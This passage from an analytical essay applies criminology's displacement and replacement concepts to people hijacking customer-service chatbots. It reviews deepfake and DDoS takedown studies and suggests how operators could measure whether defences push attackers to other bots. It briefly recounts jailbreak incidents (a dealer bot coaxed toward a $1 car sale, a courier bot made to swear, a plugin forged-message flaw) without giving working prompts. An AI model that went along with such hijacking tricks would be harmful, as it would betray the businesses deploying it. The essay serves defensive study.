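Some research on online abuse gives much less reason for optimism than the reviews do. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied fake sexual images of real people around two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and required platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for these images, closed after a service provider dropped it.

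The researchers counted weekly posts on 4chan and two other forums, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors, from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site whose combined activity had followed a similar path before the events. They took any later gap between the section and its control as the estimated effect.

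Activity rose above the synthetic control on all three sites. Each week, the deepfake section of Website A averaged 737 more posts than expected and 111 more people who hadn't posted in the previous two months. Website B's section for AI-generated images gained about 103 posts a week, and a section of 4chan where people ask for sexual material gained almost 3,300. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 per cent were requests for deepfakes.

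To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for the comparison sections, as if the events had targeted them. None diverged as sharply as the deepfake sections. This test is weak for 4chan, which had only ten sections to compare, so each had a one in ten chance of showing the largest gap by chance. On Website B, two other sections, one for fakes and one for celebrities, probably contained deepfakes but showed no significant change.

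The cause is hard to identify because the law and the closure came too close together to separate their effects. The rise on Website A also began in mid-March, before either event but around a British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote.

The researchers conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites, but they didn't follow individuals, so they can't show that the new posters came from MrDeepfakes. Many probably didn't, because MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Even if it was several times busier towards the end, its users could hardly account for even the increase on Website A. Better image generators may explain some of the rest, since they would have helped the deepfake sections more than the ordinary pornography used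 as a control.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore provide good evidence that the law and the closure didn't reduce deepfakes on these forums, and weaker evidence of displacement. Their history of MrDeepfakes does hint at displacement, since the site opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) studied a police operation against websites that sell DDoS attacks. They used records of attacks worldwide, so they didn't have to guess where customers would go. The first wave of closures cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, but for six weeks at most, and a second wave had hardly any effect. Since the total recovered, either customers of the closed sites found other sellers or new customers replaced them.

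Strictly, displacement covers only changes that the same offenders make, such as a banned prankster moving to another company's bot. The second possibility is replacement, in which a stranger turns up the next day and tries the same trick. The difference matters to an operator that bans hijackers.

### Why one bot can replace another

A blocked attacker can reach another shop's bot in seconds, so distance doesn't protect bots as it protects streets. Street offenders prefer areas they know, because in a strange neighbourhood they have to learn where to look and how to get away. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing argues that a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security.

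Hijackers' skills also transfer well. A message that works on one bot often works on similar ones, whereas a burglar used to back doors may be bad at getting through front ones. After the maker of the most popular chatbot plugin fixed its forged-message flaw, attackers could still use the same trick on the second most popular one. Drug dealers who move may also find that rivals already control the next street, but hijackers don't compete for access to a bot. Some even help each other. The makers of ChipotlAI Max, for example, invited people to copy the method on other companies' bots.

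Suppose a bot refuses to write a computer program that someone values at $3 (the numbers are invented). Finding another bot takes effort they value at $1, and that bot has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. Moving is barely worthwhile, with an expected gain of $1.50 − $1 = $0.50. A published list of bots that work reduces the effort to 10 cents and raises the chance to 90 per cent, so the expected gain rises to $2.70 − $0.10 = $2.60.

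Ashley Beauchamp wanted a response from DPD, so a rude poem about another courier would not have helped him. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects people who act out of emotion to move less often than those who want money, especially once someone has fixed what upset them. If DPD's bot had refused to swear, Beauchamp might have complained on X in his own words. Someone who wants to embarrass a particular brand could also switch methods and fake a screenshot, which no security on the real bot can prevent. Pranksters with no particular grievance can move more easily, but they still need a company that their audience has heard of.

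When many bots come from one supplier, a single update can stop attackers from switching among them. Horwitz told Business Insider that he thought several hundred dealers used Fullpath's bots. Reporters from The Autopian and Motor1 tried to buy a car for $1 from Fullpath bots at other dealers and failed. Nobody had tested those bots before Fullpath tightened its restrictions, so they might have refused anyway. Even if the update did protect them, this isn't diffusion of benefits, because Fullpath had updated those bots too. Diffusion would mean fewer attempts on dealers who bought their bots from other suppliers.

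Criminologists call displacement benign if the new offence does less harm, as when a hijacker gives up on a bot that can pay refunds and plays with one that only answers questions. It is malign if the new offence does more harm, for example if large companies' defences push thieves towards small shops that can't absorb the loss. Thieves might also turn to a company's staff. CREST Research, a British centre that studies security threats, describes how port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port introduced new security measures, with some helping smugglers get past the checks.

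### What operators would have to record

No operator seems to have published the six counts needed to calculate the quotient. A company could get the two for its own bot from its chat logs, provided that it used the same definition of an attempt for both periods. Otherwise, a new detector that spots more attacks would make attempts appear to rise just as the bot became safer. The company would also have to include failed attempts and report the total number of conversations, since a bot with twice as many visitors will probably attract more hijackers.

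The other four counts have to come from other companies, and choosing those companies is difficult. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises choosing a group of likely substitutes that is logically connected to the protected target, similar in size and free of other influences. Size matters because a small shift can go unnoticed in a large group. If all 60 attempts that the invented login prevented had spread across the 17,474 websites where Kaya and colleagues found chatbot plugins, there would have been only one extra attempt for every 291 sites.

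A clean control group is even harder to find, because displaced hijackers can reach almost any public bot. If some move to bots in the control group, C rises and hides the displacement, as the viral trick did in the example. Bots that only existing customers can reach would be better shielded from displaced hijackers, but their users may behave differently from the public.

A supplier could solve much of this by itself. Fullpath, for instance, could randomly divide its dealers into regions, introduce a new defence in half of them, and compare attempts on protected and unprotected bots in those regions with attempts in the regions it left alone. Hijackers can move between regions, so some would still reach the control group. The supplier could publish weekly totals without naming any dealer or revealing a trick that works. The experiment would need to run for several months, since the fall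 in DDoS attacks disappeared within six weeks.

The supplier couldn't tell from totals alone whether the same people had moved. It could check whether unusual wording that failed on one dealer's bot appeared on another's within the hour, although two strangers might have copied it from the same post. Matching browsers or accounts would be stronger evidence, but would require tracking honest customers from one business to another. Sorting attempts by apparent motive would also help, because the total could stay the same if jokers gave up and people seeking free computing took their place.

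The timing of the first count also matters. Fullpath's figure of more than 3,000 attempts would be a poor choice for A0, even with a clear definition of an attempt, because it comes from a weekend when the bot was famous. Attempts would probably have fallen sharply the following week whatever the company did, and using the quotient would have meant attributing the whole fall to the new defence.
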